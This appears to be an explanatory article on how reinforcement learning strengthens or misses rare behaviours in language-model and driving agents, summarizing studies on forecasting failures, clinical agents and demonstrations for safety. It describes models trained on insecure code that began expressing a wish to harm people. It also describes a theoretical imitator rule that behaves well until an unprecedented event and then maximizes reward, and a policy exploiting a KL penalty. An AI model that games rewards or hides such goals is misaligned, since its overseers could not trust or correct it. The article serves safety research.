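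A rewarded response appears more and more often. If each reward raised its probability by 20%, a one-in-100,000 response would become common after about 600,000 rollouts. Penalizing one failure may also make related failures less likely, but the extent is hard to predict.

### Searching for failures before release

Developers can look for rare failures without waiting for them to appear in samples. Jones and colleagues measure the probability p that a query produces a particular harmful output. If the output's exact wording is fixed, this takes a single pass through the model, because the model gives every token a probability. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p). Among the most dangerous queries, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In 86% of their misuse tests, forecasts from 900 queries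 came within a factor of ten of the highest probability among 90,000 queries. The method assumes that test queries resemble those after release, and developers have to choose the output to look for in advance.

Training against a rare failure also requires realistic examples of it, which take many samples to collect. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) sampled 50 million short responses to each of 20 prompts from a small language model, so that a one-in-100,000 behavior would appear about 500 times per prompt. It then compared more efficient ways of producing such examples. Instructing the model to show the behavior took little computation, but the results differed greatly from the model's spontaneous failures, and more computation barely helped. Finetuning on real examples eventually did better, but only after about a million model runs. A developer who trains only on prompted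 failures may therefore miss the forms that failures take in ordinary use.

### A gap in the training of clinical agents

Good behavior can also be too rare for RL to strengthen. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, tested this on simulated patients with chest or abdominal pain. Their agent, a language model with four billion parameters, starts with an incomplete case and can ask for findings one at a time, such as the result of a heart tracing, before it chooses one of five actions. The reward is the value of that action for the patient's true condition, minus 0.03 per question. Because Murphy and Saenz wrote the simulator, they could calculate the best procedure exactly. In one emergency, the best procedure is to ask four questions and then start emergency treatment, which earns 0.83.

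The researchers finetuned the model on dialogues that followed the best procedure, with some or all of the high-risk cases removed. Before applying RL, they sampled 12 attempts at each high-risk case to check whether the model could still handle it. They counted a case as supported if at least one attempt scored within 0.03 of the best procedure, a form of pass@12.

With all high-risk examples removed, the model never chose emergency treatment, and no high-risk case was supported. With 30% of them kept, it chose emergency treatment in 21% of attempts, and all 14 high-risk test cases were supported, but its average score on those cases was still poor. The researchers tried to repair the second model with two RL methods. One gave extra reward for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition, and the other trained the questioning and the final decision separately.

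| Training | Average score, all cases | Average score, high-risk | High-risk cases supported | All cases supported | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with few high-risk examples | 0.337 | −0.285 | 14 of 14 | 93% | 3.0 |
| Then RL with credit for informative questions | 0.236 | 0.092 | 2 of 14 | 45% | 2.2 |
| Then RL with separate training of questions and decisions | 0.292 | 0.040 | 5 of 14 | 41% | 4.3 |

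With both methods, the model avoided the worst outcomes more often, but neither made the correct procedure reliable. In most high-risk cases, the model could no longer produce that procedure even once in 12 attempts. It asked too few questions with the first method and too many with the second, where the share of low-risk cases it supported fell from 92% to 16%.

The experiment provides limited evidence about rare behavior in particular. Each method had one training run, and only 14 test cases were high-risk. Performance also fell on ordinary cases, so RL may have damaged the policy in general. The experiment does show that passing a support test does not guarantee repair.

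### Why a possible behavior may not be reinforced

A support test checks whether the model ever succeeds, but an RL update also depends on the other attempts in the group. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at handling an emergency. In one, it follows the best procedure and scores 0.83. In three, it asks one question, admits the patient to the hospital and scores 0.17. In the other four, it sends the patient home and scores −0.9. The average is about −0.28. The correct attempt is 1.11 above the average, while the three mediocre attempts are each 0.45 above it, or 1.36 in total. The update therefore pushes the model more strongly toward admission than toward emergency treatment, and as admission becomes more common, the model may stop producing the correct response.

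Reinforcement learning also makes few of its updates on rare situations. Murphy and Saenz's settings imply that a run covered about 240 cases, of which perhaps 8 to 17 were high-risk. The agent can't tell at the start which cases are high-risk, so a habit learned from ordinary patients carries over to emergencies.

Their experiment on medication refills shows this more clearly, because the average score rose. RL that rewarded only the outcome raised it from 0.318 to 0.431 and cut the number of questions from 2.8 to 1.3 per case, but the average score on high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032. This was also a single run, with seven high-risk test cases.

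A similar problem affects models that drive cars. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into the path of a vehicle in real camera images. For each of 300 such scenes, they sampled a group of 32 plans from ReCogDrive, a driving model built on a vision-language model and trained by imitation. Only 26.3% of the groups would have changed the policy at all under RL, and only 1.3% would have reinforced a safe plan. So in about 95% of the groups that would have changed the policy, RL would have favored plans that were better than the rest but still unsafe.

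### Imitation as a restraint

If RL has trouble finding actions that imitation made rare, it should also have trouble finding harmful strategies that people rarely demonstrate, which would make the limit partly a safety benefit.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a reason to expect such a restraint. It proposes that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and that post-training mostly selects and refines one of them, the assistant. One piece of evidence is that some models trained to write insecure code when nobody asked for it also began to express a wish to harm people, as if the training had selected a malicious character. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly requested insecure code.

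If this account is right, misbehavior should usually have familiar causes, such as resentment or ambition, so auditors would know what to look for. It could still be severe, because pretraining text includes many villains.

Another argument for the restraint is that a model learns very little from RL per unit of computation. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that RL makes available roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same computation. On that estimate, most of what a model knows would still come from imitation even if developers used as much computation for RL as for pretraining.

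But a little information can change behavior a lot. Raising a response's probability from 0.1% to 90% takes less than ten bits. Changing what a model tries to achieve might also take far less information than teaching it the facts it learned in pretraining. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the puzzle that RL on language models works much better than information-based estimates would suggest.

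### How the restraint could weaken

The opposing view is that more RL will gradually override the human pattern, because RL reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not a person would do it. In the permissions experiment, training on the task reward alone made safe behavior much less common. AlphaGo Zero shows that RL can, in the right setting, build a complete strategy without human examples.

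Marks and colleagues accept that much larger post-training could produce goals that belong to no learned character. They also say that their account did not seem to become less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. That is an informal impression, and it doesn't establish how much RL it would take to produce such goals.

A KL penalty may not preserve the restraint either. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty keeps a policy close to the imitator, but not necessarily to the people being imitated. A careful imitator is uncertain in unfamiliar situations, so it gives some probability to actions those people would never take. Making a one-in-a-million action certain adds only 13.8 to the KL divergence, or about 0.014 per token over a 1,000-token response.

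The proof considers an ideal imitator that assigns a probability to every computable rule, favoring simpler ones. For any rule that fits the demonstrations, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then maximizes reward. No demonstration recorded before the event can distinguish the two. If the longer rule takes 20 more bits to describe, the imitator must assign it at least about a millionth of the original's probability. More demonstrations help only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, which happens extremely slowly.

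Real networks only approximate this ideal. Cohen and colleagues also finetuned a policy with RL while penalizing departures from Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained language model. The policy exploited the fact that the model tends not to rule out simple behaviors. The researchers describe the results as bad but not catastrophic.

Posterior behavioral cloning adds variety to a model's actions so that later reinforcement learning can find good ones. If the reward is flawed, the same variety can also help reinforcement learning find bad ones. Broad coverage is therefore safest when the reward reliably distinguishes good actions from bad ones.

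### Choosing demonstrations for safety

When a model lacks a necessary safe response, demonstrating it directly can be more efficient than waiting for RL to find it. Theodoridis and colleagues did this for emergency braking. They kept the recorded route but calculated a new speed for each moment, using the constant deceleration

a = min(v² / 2d, 8 m/s²)

where v is the starting speed and d is the distance to a point one meter before the obstacle. A car traveling at 10 m/s with 10 meters to stop would brake at 5 m/s². A third of the training examples showed this braking. Another third had objects beside the vehicle's path, where braking was unnecessary, and the rest were ordinary scenes.

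Before finetuning, showing the model the obstacle raised the share of safe plans by 0.5 percentage points. After only 276 updates, it raised the share by 41.4 points. For animals, which were absent from the new examples, the increase grew from 0.1 to 28.1 points. The model's score on normal driving barely changed, from 86.2 to 86.0. A few demonstrated behaviors can therefore cover many situations if the model can already detect the danger.

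Marks and colleagues similarly suggest shaping a language model's character by training it on additional stories about AI systems that behave well, especially in ways that fiction rarely shows, such as being comfortable with being turned off.

Removing harmful examples from the pretraining data makes reinforcement learning with a flawed reward less likely to find and strengthen harmful behavior, but it also leaves fewer failures to penalize. If filtering cuts a failure's frequency from one in 100,000 to one in ten million, it prevents 99% of occurrences, but a training run of a million rollouts will probably contain no instances of the failure. To reduce it further, developers would have to search for the situations that trigger it and demonstrate the right response there.
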